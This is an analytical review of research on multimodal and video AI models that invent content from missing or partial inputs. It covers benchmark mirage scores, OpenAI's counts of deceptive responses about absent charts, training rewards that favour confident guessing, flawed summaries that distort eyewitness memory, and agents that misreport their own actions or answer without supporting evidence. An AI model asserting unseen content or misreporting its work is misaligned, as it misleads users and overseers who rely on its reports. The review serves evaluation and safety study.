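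### Accuracy without the images

The same paper introduces a second measure, which concerns correct answers and not admissions:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The researchers calculated it for four models on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, Video-MME and VideoMMMU, use videos, and the models normally received up to 50 frames from each video. Each model's average was between 70 and 80%. Averages for the benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99% and were highest for the medical ones.

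These results do not show whether a model would have reported the missing input, because the prompts required an answer. The prompts for the two video benchmarks required the model to select exactly one option. The mirage score is therefore closer to the blind tests than to Phantom-0, although nobody told the models that the images were missing.

Unlike the share-kept formula from the blind tests, the mirage score does not correct for chance. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has yes-or-no questions. A model that answers 80% of them correctly with the images and flips a coin without them gets a mirage score of 50/80, or 63%. The correction also matters when there are more options. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 71%, but it kept only

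(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) ≈ 57%

of its advantage over chance.

Asadi and colleagues report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. This is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. On yes-or-no questions, guessing by coin flip without the images would be enough to reach that score, unless the model was perfect with them. The paper's counts also contradict the claim in two cases. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and 68.8% with them, so the images added almost 37 points. The images also added slightly more than the text alone provided on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions.

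The researchers propose to repair benchmarks by removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without its image. For three models, this left only 23 to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Guessing could account for much of the loss, since three independent guesses at a five-option question include a correct one with probability

1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%

This method has the same weakness as the screening for Video-Index, because it keeps the questions that these particular models tend to get wrong. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

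### Why telling a model to guess lowered its score

One might expect a model that is willing to answer to do equally well whether or not the tester mentions that the image is missing. To check this, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three still-image benchmarks in two ways. In one, they left out the images without comment. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and give its reason.

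The model was less accurate with the announcement on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 academic subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without the announcement in 23 and worse in five. If the two prompts worked equally well, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand trials.

The researchers suggest that when the prompt tells the model to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question's wording and general knowledge. When the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing, they think the model answers as if there were one, making up a scene that fits the question. This may draw on patterns in the benchmark that the model would not otherwise use.

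The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat leading models that had the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own questions gave it a large advantage over both. The result shows that the text contains usable patterns, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 uses them only when it assumes there is an image.

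A simpler explanation may be that the second prompt not only announced the missing image but also invited a guess and asked for a written reason. Either addition could have changed how carefully the model worked. A tester could separate these effects by announcing the missing image and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Whatever the cause, a blind baseline may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the input if the prompt says the input is missing. This applies to the tests by Zhang and colleagues and Song and colleagues, which told models either to rely on knowledge or that they would not see the video. The size of the effect on video benchmarks is unknown, because this comparison covered one model and only still images. Leaving out the video without telling the model can also lower its score if it refuses to answer, which probably happened to Gemini 1.5 Pro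 on Video-MME. A developer who wants to find every guessable question should therefore test prompts that mention the missing video and prompts that don't.

### Missing, black and unrelated videos

Much of the evidence on video comes from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, which tested ten models on 1,721 questions about 598 short, silent clips. Some clips show staged household scenes, and others come from cameras worn during everyday tasks. The questions have no answer options, and the basic prompt calls for a brief, direct answer based only on the video. A language model then sorts the responses into definite answers, hedged guesses and refusals.

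The researchers removed the video, replaced it with ten seconds of black, or swapped in an unrelated clip. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of questions each refused to answer. The first four columns use questions that can be answered from the original clip. For the fourth, the prompt said the model could guess or refuse. The last column uses the unaltered clip with questions that cannot be answered from it.

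| Model | No video | Black video | Unrelated video | Black video, refusal allowed | Real video without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.3% | 73.0% | 58.9% | 100% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 43.0% | 66.8% | 98.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 43.9% | 89.2% | 64.2% | 100% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.7% | 2.5% | 20.3% | 99.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 55.1% | 6.1% |
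| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% | 3.2% |

GPT-6.1 Terra refused most questions about a black video but almost none when there was no video. A model can detect that a black clip is abnormal, but it has no frames to check when the file is missing. A developer who tests only with black videos could therefore conclude that a model handles missing input well, even though it would answer confidently after a failed upload.

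The refusal rates may also overstate how often models reported that they had no video. The judge counted any claim that the question couldn't be answered from the video as a refusal. "The video doesn't show her hair color" would therefore count, although it implies that the model watched a video. Even with refusals counted this broadly, all ten models answered more than half of the questions when the video was missing.

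When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B which instrument the camera wearer was playing, it answered "guitar" whether it was given the right video, a black video, an unrelated video or no video. The answer was correct, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed that the model gave it regardless of the input.

When the prompt allowed it to refuse, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 99.5% of the questions about black videos and 87% of a similar set with no video. The model could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, but it rarely indicated this unless the prompt gave it the option to refuse. REVEAL's low scores on blank cooking videos may partly reflect the same tendency.

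### Content that the video only suggests

Questions about missing videos are an extreme case. Real recordings more often show the scene but not the answer, and sometimes they contain a clue. In one clip, a person has plugged in a glue gun and takes glue sticks out of a bag. The question is what the person will do next, but the clip ends before that happens. A good response would be that the person will probably load the gun, and it would cite the glue gun as the reason.

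The benchmark has 429 such questions. On average, the ten models gave an answer that fit the clue for 76.8% of them, but expressed it as a guess for only 1.1%. They presented nearly all the rest as fact. Without the video, the models gave a fitting answer for 47.6%, so general knowledge supplied much of the content and the video added about 29 points.

The researchers conclude that the models see the evidence but misjudge whether it is sufficient. Their support for the first part is good. On questions the clip answers, accuracy was 83 to 98% with the video and 24 to 42% without it. GPT-6.1 Terra agreed with a correct suggestion in the question 98.5% of the time and with a wrong one only 2.0% of the time. The open models could also tell correct suggestions from wrong ones with the video, but hardly at all without it.

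These results look much better than those in *Mirage*. By the same formula, the ten models' mirage scores on the answerable questions would be 27 to 45%, compared with averages of 70 to 80% in *Mirage*. The lack of answer options probably explains part of the difference, because a model cannot pick the most likely option or gain points by guessing at random. The questions are also about concrete things, such as which tool a person is using, in clips of a minute or less.

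The more pessimistic studies mostly use harder tests. REVEAL uses events in an unnatural order, and Video-Index consists of questions that small models got wrong. The findings are compatible, because a model can recognize a tool in a short clip and still fail to follow a sequence. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* adds that a model that sees a clip clearly may still falsely describe things outside it.

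The open models had particular trouble with questions about events before or after the clip. When the prompt allowed refusals, InternVL3.5-8B refused 56.0% of the unanswerable questions about details that were too small or blurred, but only 13.6% of those about events outside the clip. Unlike a blurred label, an unrecorded event gives no visible sign that something is missing. In one example, a man is already at his desk when the recording starts, and Qwen3-VL-32B describes what he did before sitting down.

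Questions can also introduce false content. When a question presupposed an event that never happened, such as a lamp going out, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted the premise 46.7% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.7%. Telling models that the video clearly showed the answer had little effect by comparison, and often made them slightly more likely to refuse.

### Developers' tests with missing images

OpenAI tested its own models by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measuring how often the responses were deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* gives o3's rate as 86.7% and describes the failures as confident answers about images that did not exist.

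OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for almost exactly this situation by removing important content from some requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The 9% rate shows that the model had learned to do this when charts were missing, but it may not do so as reliably when a video is missing or when the prompt insists on an answer.

Later models in the same series did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the prompt set strict output rules, such as giving only an integer, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. With looser rules, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. The 9% in the earlier card is a rate of deceptive responses, not attempted answers, so it may not be directly comparable.

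According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the output rules over stating that it could not answer. This explanation fits the difference between the model's two scores, but it doesn't account for the 20-point rise under the looser rules or for why strict rules had almost no effect on GPT-5.1. Benchmark prompts often require a single letter, so a model that follows instructions closely may look worse in such tests than in ordinary conversation.

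Over the same two versions, the share of deceptive responses in ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, according to OpenAI's automated monitors. Missing images presumably make up a small part of that traffic, so the overall deception rate can fall while this failure becomes more common. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) check for deception in conversations that resemble real traffic, but they don't include the missing-image test. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure responses to disallowed requests, not to missing images.

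*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's test for input hallucinations, in which a model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the content of a missing input. That definition covers more than images, so the results would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's rates for missing charts.

### Whether training rewards the wrong answer

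OpenAI attributes such failures partly to reinforcement learning. If a grader rewards responses that look successful, a model may learn to sound confident even when it is uncertain. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize a related cause. Developers usually build these models on language models that are already good at predicting answers from text, so training on images and questions may teach a model to rely on the text, which is easier, and ignore the image.

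A simple calculation shows why the usual scoring would encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission both earn nothing. A model then never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs c points and the model has a probability b of being right, a guess earns on average

b − c(1 − b)

Admitting that the video is missing scores better than guessing only if b, the model's accuracy without the video, is below c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2% of Video-MME questions correctly without the video, so with that penalty it would still score higher on the benchmark by guessing on every question.

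OpenAI's results support this explanation to some extent. The rate fell from 87% to 9% after the company began rewarding admissions. However, GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and reducing a behavior with a reward does not show what caused the behavior.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions. The target responses differed only for 147 questions where the video contained a clue but not the answer. For those questions, one copy learned to give a hedged guess and name the clue, and the other learned to refuse.

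When the prompt allowed guesses and refusals, the first copy answered 40.4% of such questions in the benchmark with suitable hedged guesses, up from 1.6% before training. The second refused 91.6% of them, but it also refused 15.7% of the questions that the video did answer, up from 2.7% before training. The researchers did not change the part of the model that processes images, so the training must have changed how the model responded to the same visual information. This is good evidence that a small number of examples can determine whether a model asserts, hedges or refuses, but only indirect evidence about missing videos, which were not part of the training.

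Training a model to guess can also make it worse at detecting missing input. Another copy, trained to guess under both the basic prompt and the one that allowed refusals, gave suitable guesses for 50.2% of the questions with clues. But it refused only 63.5% of the questions about black videos, down from 99.5% for the original model.

One result does not fit a simple version of the reward explanation, in which training a model to reason toward correct answers is enough to cause mirages. Under the basic prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, refused 89.2% of questions about black videos, while the ordinary version refused 2.5%. Reasoning before answering may give a model more opportunity to notice that something is wrong, which could outweigh any harm from the rewards. To separate the two effects, a developer could train copies of one model on questions with some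 images removed, reward one copy for answering and another for admitting that the image is missing, and compare their mirage rates as training proceeds.

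## Deployed video search, summaries and reports

A tester controls what a model receives in a benchmark, but in a product the company's software controls it, and the user usually sees only the answer. An outsider can upload an altered recording to a chat app but can't alter the YouTube videos that a search system finds. Studies of deployed systems therefore mostly compare the finished text with the recording it is supposed to describe.

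### What the products process

By default, Gemini receives one frame per second along with the sound. *How does Gemini process videos?*, a blog post that quotes an earlier version of Google's documentation, adds that the software reduces the sound to a single channel and inserts a timestamp every second. The post puts the total at about 300 tokens per second, including unspecified metadata. That is about ten more than the frame and sound require, so the metadata may be mostly timestamps. But the total is approximate, and a title sent once at the start would not show up in it.

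*Google's Gemini models add native video understanding*, an article in The Decoder, describes a system that processes YouTube links by transcribing the audio and analyzing one frame per second. Google's token rates, however, suggest that the model receives the sound itself rather than a transcript. The difference matters for questions about sounds such as a crash or a scream, which a transcript of the speech would leave out.

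The agentic mode, in which the model chooses what to load, works for uploads and YouTube videos. tbreak (2026) reports that it is available in Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Developers can choose between this mode and the older one, according to techdevnotes (2026), a log of changes to technical documentation. The same model may therefore receive quite different evidence from the same video, depending on which mode the developer chose.

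Developers can check whether a video reached the model. Gemini returns a usage record that counts the tokens of each type of input. When APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, sent a ten-second clip, the record listed a few text tokens and 660 video tokens, which is exactly ten frames at the low-resolution rate of 66 tokens each. If the record has no video entry, the model never received the video. Checking the record is a better safeguard against mirages than asking the model, but it shows only that the frames arrived. The model may still have answered from the wording of the question.

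GPT-6 Astra accepts only text and images, so it has no access to a video's soundtrack unless the developer supplies a transcript with the frames. The ChatGPT app could select frames from an uploaded video, transcribe its speech or do both before the model starts, so the model's input limits don't show which of these it receives. YouTube has a title and description for each video, and often a transcript, so a good answer from its feature for asking questions about a video is not evidence that a model processed the frames.

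### Search answers that cite a video

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, tested whether the YouTube videos Gemini 2.5 Pro cites support its claims. They sent the model 1,000 medical questions, 1,000 general ones and 109 about economics, and asked for claims backed by YouTube videos. They kept claims of at least 60 characters that cited a single video, which left 11,943 claim-video pairs.

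For each video, they collected the title, description and upload date, and transcribed the audio with Whisper. Three language models then separately judged whether this text supported the claim. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7%, for Grok 4.1 Fast on medical claims, to 18.7%, for GPT-5.2 on general ones.

Most of that range comes from disagreement about one type of error. The paper gives each error type as a share of the unsupported claims. The table converts these figures to shares of all 4,080 general claims and leaves out a few rare types.

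| Judge | Unsupported | Contradicts the video | Overstates it | Adds details it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 5.7% |

All three judges found that 1 to 2% of the claims contradicted the video and that about 5% added details it did not contain. They disagreed mainly about exaggeration. For example, according to one video, 40% of cases of an eye cancer come from a faulty gene that can be inherited or acquired, but Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that about 40% come from an inherited mutation. Two judges called this claim overstated, and the third called it unverifiable.

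Other errors are simpler. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that one subtype of autism accounted for about 14% of cases, when the video gave 19%. It also attributed a remark about Tajikistan's government to Turkmenistan. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello point out that users are unlikely to notice such errors, because an exact number makes a claim sound more authoritative and checking it may mean searching through an hour of video.

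Two people checked the judges on about 100 claims each. Gemini 3 Flash had accepted half of the claims in each sample and rejected the other half. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of the claims and with the other on 80 to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the less strict annotator accepted, so some readers would consider its 18.7% too high.

The lower figures could be too low. One annotator checked about 50 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and found none unsupported. But if 5% of all accepted claims were unsupported, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 8% of the time. An error rate of that size would roughly double Gemini 3 Flash's estimate.

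### Claims that depart from the transcript

The researchers also looked for features that unsupported claims have in common. One was noun overlap, the share of a claim's noun phrases that appear in the transcript, title or description. They estimated its effect with logistic regression, which models the probability p that a claim is unsupported as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the claim or the video. The coefficient for noun overlap was between −1.6 and −3.1, depending on the judge and the subject. With the other features held equal, the odds of being unsupported were therefore about 5 to 21 times higher for a claim with none of its noun phrases in the video's text than for a claim with all of them there. Claims whose meaning was far from anything in the transcript were also more likely to be unsupported. Similarity to the title made no consistent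 difference.

This link is partly built into the audit, because the judges had only the video's text and were bound to reject many claims that departed from it. The link could still be useful, since a user or a program could check the claims with unfamiliar names and numbers first.

Longer claims also failed more often: each additional word raised the odds of failure by about 3 to 9%. Because the audit excluded very short claims, it may have slightly overstated the system's overall error rate.

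### What an audit without frames can show

The judges saw no frames, so they could not confirm claims that only the picture supported. If a cooking video showed someone adding two eggs but nobody said the number, the judges would mark "two eggs" as unverifiable.

To test how much leaving out the video mattered, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash both the video and the text for 997 claims, about half of which had been judged unsupported. The model accepted 624 claims, about 125 more than before. This suggests that the text-only method had wrongly rejected about a quarter of the unsupported claims in this sample. But a model may change some verdicts whenever it judges the same claims again, and claims chosen because it rejected them have more room to move toward acceptance. A second text-only run would have shown how much of the change came from the frames. The model cited visual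 evidence in only 16% of its decisions.

The audit also can't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro watched the videos behind its supported claims. A claim that matches the transcript may have come from the transcript, as in the substitution tests, or from general knowledge, especially in medicine, where many videos repeat the same facts. The model could write a true sentence about diabetes from memory and then find a video that agrees with it. That may be good enough for a user who only wants accurate health information, but it is a problem when the question is about what a particular video shows.

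A tester could separate these sources by uploading copies of the same videos with the sound removed, the picture blacked out, or one spoken number changed. If the model still makes a claim after each of these changes, the claim probably did not come from the video. This would test how the model uses a video it has been given, but not how the search system chooses which videos to cite.

Checking claims one by one also can't detect what an answer leaves out. A summary can contain only supported statements and still omit the main event.

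### Summaries that left out the crash

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested this with two 25-second animated clips. In each, a red car reaches an intersection, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one intersection has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for a total of 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

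Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, they left out 51.6% of the details that the researchers classed as central. Each summary contained seven to 21 errors, and 60% of the summaries added things not in the clip, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the roadway.

The length requirement may explain some of the additions, since 300 words is a lot for 25 seconds of simple animation. But it can't explain the omissions, because describing a collision would have helped fill the 300 words.

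Frame sampling could explain part of the result. At one frame per second, a collision that lasts half a second has about an even chance of falling between two frames. However, the pedestrian's fall and recovery should take longer, and a person lying in front of a car is a strong clue. A model told not to speculate might also omit a collision it could only infer from such a clue. A tester could check by asking the model directly whether the car hit anyone. If it answered yes, it had the information but didn't report it, while a no would mean it had missed or misunderstood the event.

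The 95% omission rate is also based on less evidence than 20 summaries would suggest. The summaries covered only four combinations of clip and system, with five summaries each, and the two clips were nearly identical. If the software selects the same frames each time, all five summaries of a clip can miss the collision for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model, and an older one by September 2026. The result shows that widely available systems can miss the central event of a short, simple video, but 95% is not a general error rate for video summaries.

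### How a wrong summary affects a witness

Companies and police departments often rely on a person to review what a model writes. In a separate experiment, Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether reading a wrong summary changes what a witness reports having seen. Participants watched one of the two clips, read a summary 24 to 48 hours later, and answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip. The main question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

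The researchers edited a ChatGPT summary to make one version that named the right sign and another that named the wrong one, so the errors in this experiment did not come directly from a model. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read the accurate version identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading version.

SmarterArticles calls the lower figure worse than a coin toss. If the two groups were about the same size, though, it is close enough to 50% to be consistent with guessing. A more useful comparison assumes that a share f of the participants simply chose the sign named in the summary, and that the rest answered correctly with probability a. Then

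f + (1 − f)a = 0.836 for the accurate summary

(1 − f)a = 0.448 for the misleading summary

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the result that, on these assumptions, about 39% of people followed the summary (f), and accuracy without any summary (a) would have been about 73%. The misleading summary would then have lowered accuracy by 28 points, and the accurate one would have raised it by about 10. The 39-point difference between the groups probably overstates the harm, because it also includes the benefit of the accurate summary. A third group whose summary did not mention the sign would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

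The participants remembered the video well overall. In the Russian-language article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, Khusainov (2026) reports that they answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average. Nearly all remembered that it was daytime, which the summaries did not mention.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the people told it was by an AI identified the sign correctly, compared with 43.4% of those told it was by a transcriber. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI gave no protection, but the experiment was too small to establish that. With roughly 80 people in each group, the uncertainty in the difference is about 15 percentage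 points either way, so the test could miss a moderate benefit from a label. A label alone is not an adequate safeguard, though, because accuracy was poor in both groups.

A question with two possible answers also can't show whether the summary changed people's memories or whether they doubted their memories and trusted the text. Either way, the result is the same for someone who relies on the witness.

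The test of the 20 summaries shows that two systems failed to report what happened in a clip, while this experiment shows that a false detail in a summary can make a human witness less reliable. The experiment did not test omissions, and someone who watched a car hit a pedestrian might well notice that a summary leaves this out. It also did not ask people to look for errors or let them replay the clip, both of which a careful reviewer could do.

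The timing of the summary may matter too. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues in which misleading information had more effect when given just before the memory test than right after the event. Participants in the new experiment read the summary shortly before the test. A person who reviews a draft on the same day as the event might be less affected.

### Police reports written from sound

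Some police departments already use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera recordings. The best-known product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. Fortune (2024) describes an early trial in Oklahoma City, where a sergeant and a police dog had searched for suspects for nearly an hour. The software wrote a report in eight seconds from the speech, radio traffic and other sounds the camera's microphone recorded. The sergeant would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing it.

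Such a report can read like an eyewitness account even though the software used no images. Audio is good evidence of what people said, but it contains no information about a silent gesture unless someone mentions it. If an officer calls a blue car black, that error will probably appear in the report, even if the camera recorded the correct color.

The sergeant considered the report completely accurate. It even included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. The software may have correctly caught a detail he missed, but he could not confirm it from memory and would have had to check the recording. The memory experiment raises the further concern that an officer who reads a false detail in a draft may later remember witnessing it.

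A more widely reported case comes from Heber City, Utah, where police began testing report-writing software in December 2025. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports that the software wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant explained in FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

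Accounts of the incident conflict. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also describes a report about an officer turning into a frog, but names *Harry Potter* as the film. It adds that Heber City was testing "similar software," which implies that the report came from somewhere else. FOX 13 identifies the program as Code Four, while the database article says that Heber City was trying both Code Four and Axon's Draft One. The incident is therefore not good evidence against Draft One in particular.

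The accounts do agree that the error occurred because the software treated dialogue from a film as part of the incident. A system that works from sound can easily make this mistake, because a transcript may not show whether a voice came from a person in the room or a television. The pictures might have helped if the screen was in view, although models that receive both sound and pictures also sometimes rely on misleading speech.

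Officers could easily catch this error because it was absurd. A plausible line from a crime drama, such as a character saying that someone has a gun, would be harder to catch. Before adopting the software, a department could test for this by staging the same incident twice, once with a crime drama playing in the background and once without. Any threat or weapon that appeared only in the first report would probably have come from the television.

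## Agents that report what they observed

Report-writing software like Draft One processes a recording once, whereas a video agent decides over several steps which parts to search or inspect before answering. Its answer may be based on frames, on another model's captions, or on nothing the agent retrieved, and its wording can be the same in each case.

### How a video agent works

Deep Video Discovery and Active Video Perception, two of the agents in the tests that revealed the answer options late, represent two common designs.

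*Deep Video Discovery* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns a video into a searchable database before it receives a question. Software cuts the video into five-second clips and keeps two frames per second. A vision model writes a caption for each clip and keeps a list of the people and objects that appear. When a question arrives, a language model acts as planner and chooses among three tools. One returns a summary of the whole video, and another finds the captions most similar to a search phrase. The third passes up to 50 frames from a chosen time range to a vision model and returns that model's answer as text. The planner must answer after at most 15 steps.

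At this rate, fifty frames cover 25 seconds. If the planner asks about a ten-minute stretch, the vision model receives one frame every 12 seconds.

*Active Video Perception* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does without the captions. A planner decides what to look for, which part of the video to inspect, and at what frame rate and resolution. A video-language model called the observer receives that part and writes short descriptions with start and end times. The reflector then reads the question and the descriptions and rates, from 0 to 1, its confidence that the descriptions are sufficient. If the rating is at least 0.7, the agent answers. Otherwise the planner tries again, but after the third round the reflector must answer whatever its confidence.

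In one example, the question is where a monument first appears on screen. The agent samples the video at one frame every two seconds and selects the interval from 1:00 to 1:10. It then inspects those ten seconds at two frames per second and higher resolution, and finds the monument on a hill in the upper left.

Wang and colleagues report that their agent, Active Video Perception, reached 74.8% accuracy on LVBench in an average of 145 seconds, while Deep Video Discovery reached 74.2% in 791 seconds. Captioning took 637 of those 791 seconds. Deep Video Discovery can reuse its captions, so it should answer a second question about the same video in about the same time as Active Video Perception. The two agents also used different models.

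In Wang and colleagues' agent, the reflector gives the answer but reads only the observer's text. They stress that the agent gets its evidence directly from the pixels, which is true of the observer. The planner in Deep Video Discovery also answers using only another model's written account of the video.

### How a report can depart from the video

Suppose an agent reports that a video shows a climber coming down a cliff on a red rope. It may have read about the rope in a caption and never inspected the frames. If the captioning model mislabeled a chain as a rope, the agent will repeat the error as something the video shows.

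The agent may also have stopped before it opened the relevant part of the video. With GPT-4o as its planner, Deep Video Discovery used at most two caption searches and two frame inspections in a row on 91.4% of questions. It scored 62.3% on LVBench with GPT-4o and 76.0% with OpenAI's o3. Zhang, Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's overconfidence and early conclusions.

Sometimes a tool returns nothing. During the same tests, for example, a safety filter in Microsoft's cloud service wrongly blocked some requests as offensive. An agent can then report the gap or fill it with a guess. The limits on steps and rounds create a similar risk, because an agent that reaches them must answer even if it has found nothing useful.

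Finally, the agent may add details as it writes. For example, the vision model may report a rope without mentioning its color, and the agent may then add one. *Fara-7B*, a 2025 report on an agent that operates web browsers, gives a similar example of an agent supplying calorie counts for a smoothie recipe without support from the screenshots.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, the agent misrepresented its own actions in 10.3% of cases and the state of its environment in 3.2%. One agent, for example, reported updating 15 files but had missed one. These percentages are shares of the failures users described, so they don't show how often agents misreport in general, and they exclude false reports that nobody caught.

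### Correct answers that the evidence does not support

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoSEAL*, measured how often video agents answer correctly without support from what they retrieved. One test compares times. An agent misses the evidence if no stretch it retrieved overlaps an annotated interval with an IoU of at least 0.05. In the other test, a language model reads the agent's record and decides whether the tool results support the answer. Both rates cover only correct answers:

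unsupported rate = correct answers without support / all correct answers

The table gives the results on LVBench for six earlier agents and for VideoSEAL, the researchers' own.

| Agent | Correct, but missed the evidence interval | Correct, but unsupported by the tool results |
|---|---|---|
| LongVT | 88.9% | 70.8% |
| Video-MTR | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| VideoMind | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| VideoAgent | 83.8% | 47.1% |
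| DrVideo | 54.7% | 41.4% |
| Ego-R1 | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| VideoSEAL | 40.6% | 11.3% |

Lucky guesses could account for many of these answers. Most of the earlier agents scored about 42% on LVBench, which has four options per question. If an agent with that score guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, 46% of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. A lucky answer is still unsupported, but guessing can explain it without any special tendency to ignore evidence.

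The first column probably overstates the problem. An agent that inspected an entire 68-minute video would have an IoU of about 0.002 with a ten-second event, so it would count as having missed the event. The same fact may also be visible at a time the annotators did not mark.

DrVideo scored 51.4% on LVBench and VideoSEAL scored 55.1%, but accuracy alone would not show most of the difference between the two agents. If the unsupported rates apply to the same questions, about 30% of DrVideo's answers were both correct and supported, compared with 49% of VideoSEAL's.

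Qiu and colleagues attribute unsupported answers to two pressures. Rewarding agents only for correct answers during training raised accuracy much faster than it raised overlap with the evidence. In use, the share of supported answers fell as an agent's record grew longer, which they interpret as pressure to settle on something plausible. But hard questions also lead to long searches, so a long record may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of unsupported answers.

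Their remedy is to have a separate video-language model, the inspector, give the final answer instead of the planner. The planner searches captions and submits stretches of video to the inspector, which receives only the question and the frames and decides whether the frames are sufficient.

VideoSEAL's 11.3% makes this design look somewhat better than it is. The inspector's proposed answer becomes part of the record, so the judge will usually find a tool result that agrees with the final answer. The benefit was more modest in a controlled comparison with the same models and search tools, where moving the task of answering to the inspector raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.1% and lowered the share of correct answers that missed the evidence interval from 48.3% to 42.1%. When the training also rewarded overlap with the evidence, that share fell only from 43.2% to 40.6%.

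The design depends on an inspector that refuses when the evidence is missing. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 16-second clips from the wrong part of the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 75.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 85.4%. Those rates are good for a single clip, but a search may submit several. If the planner submitted five wrong clips and the verdicts were independent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would accept at least one with probability

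1 − 0.758⁵ ≈ 75%

The figure for Qwen3-VL-8B is about 55%. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B did answer from a wrong clip, it was right 61.1% of the time. Some of those clips may have contained relevant evidence outside the annotated interval, but other correct answers were probably unsupported, which the inspector is supposed to prevent.

### Agents that misreport a screen

When an agent operates a computer, researchers can compare its report with a recorded screenshot. Many of these agents also receive text from the page's underlying code, which sometimes disagrees with the screenshot. For example, software might copy the text just before a price changes and take the screenshot just after.

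Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected disagreements between screenshots and page text from 38 live websites without editing the pages. When a clock, price or counter had changed, four open models reported the outdated value from the text in 38 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Given only the screenshots, the same models read 94 to 96% of all the disagreements correctly. Only 42 cases involved outdated values, so each model's rate for those cases is imprecise.

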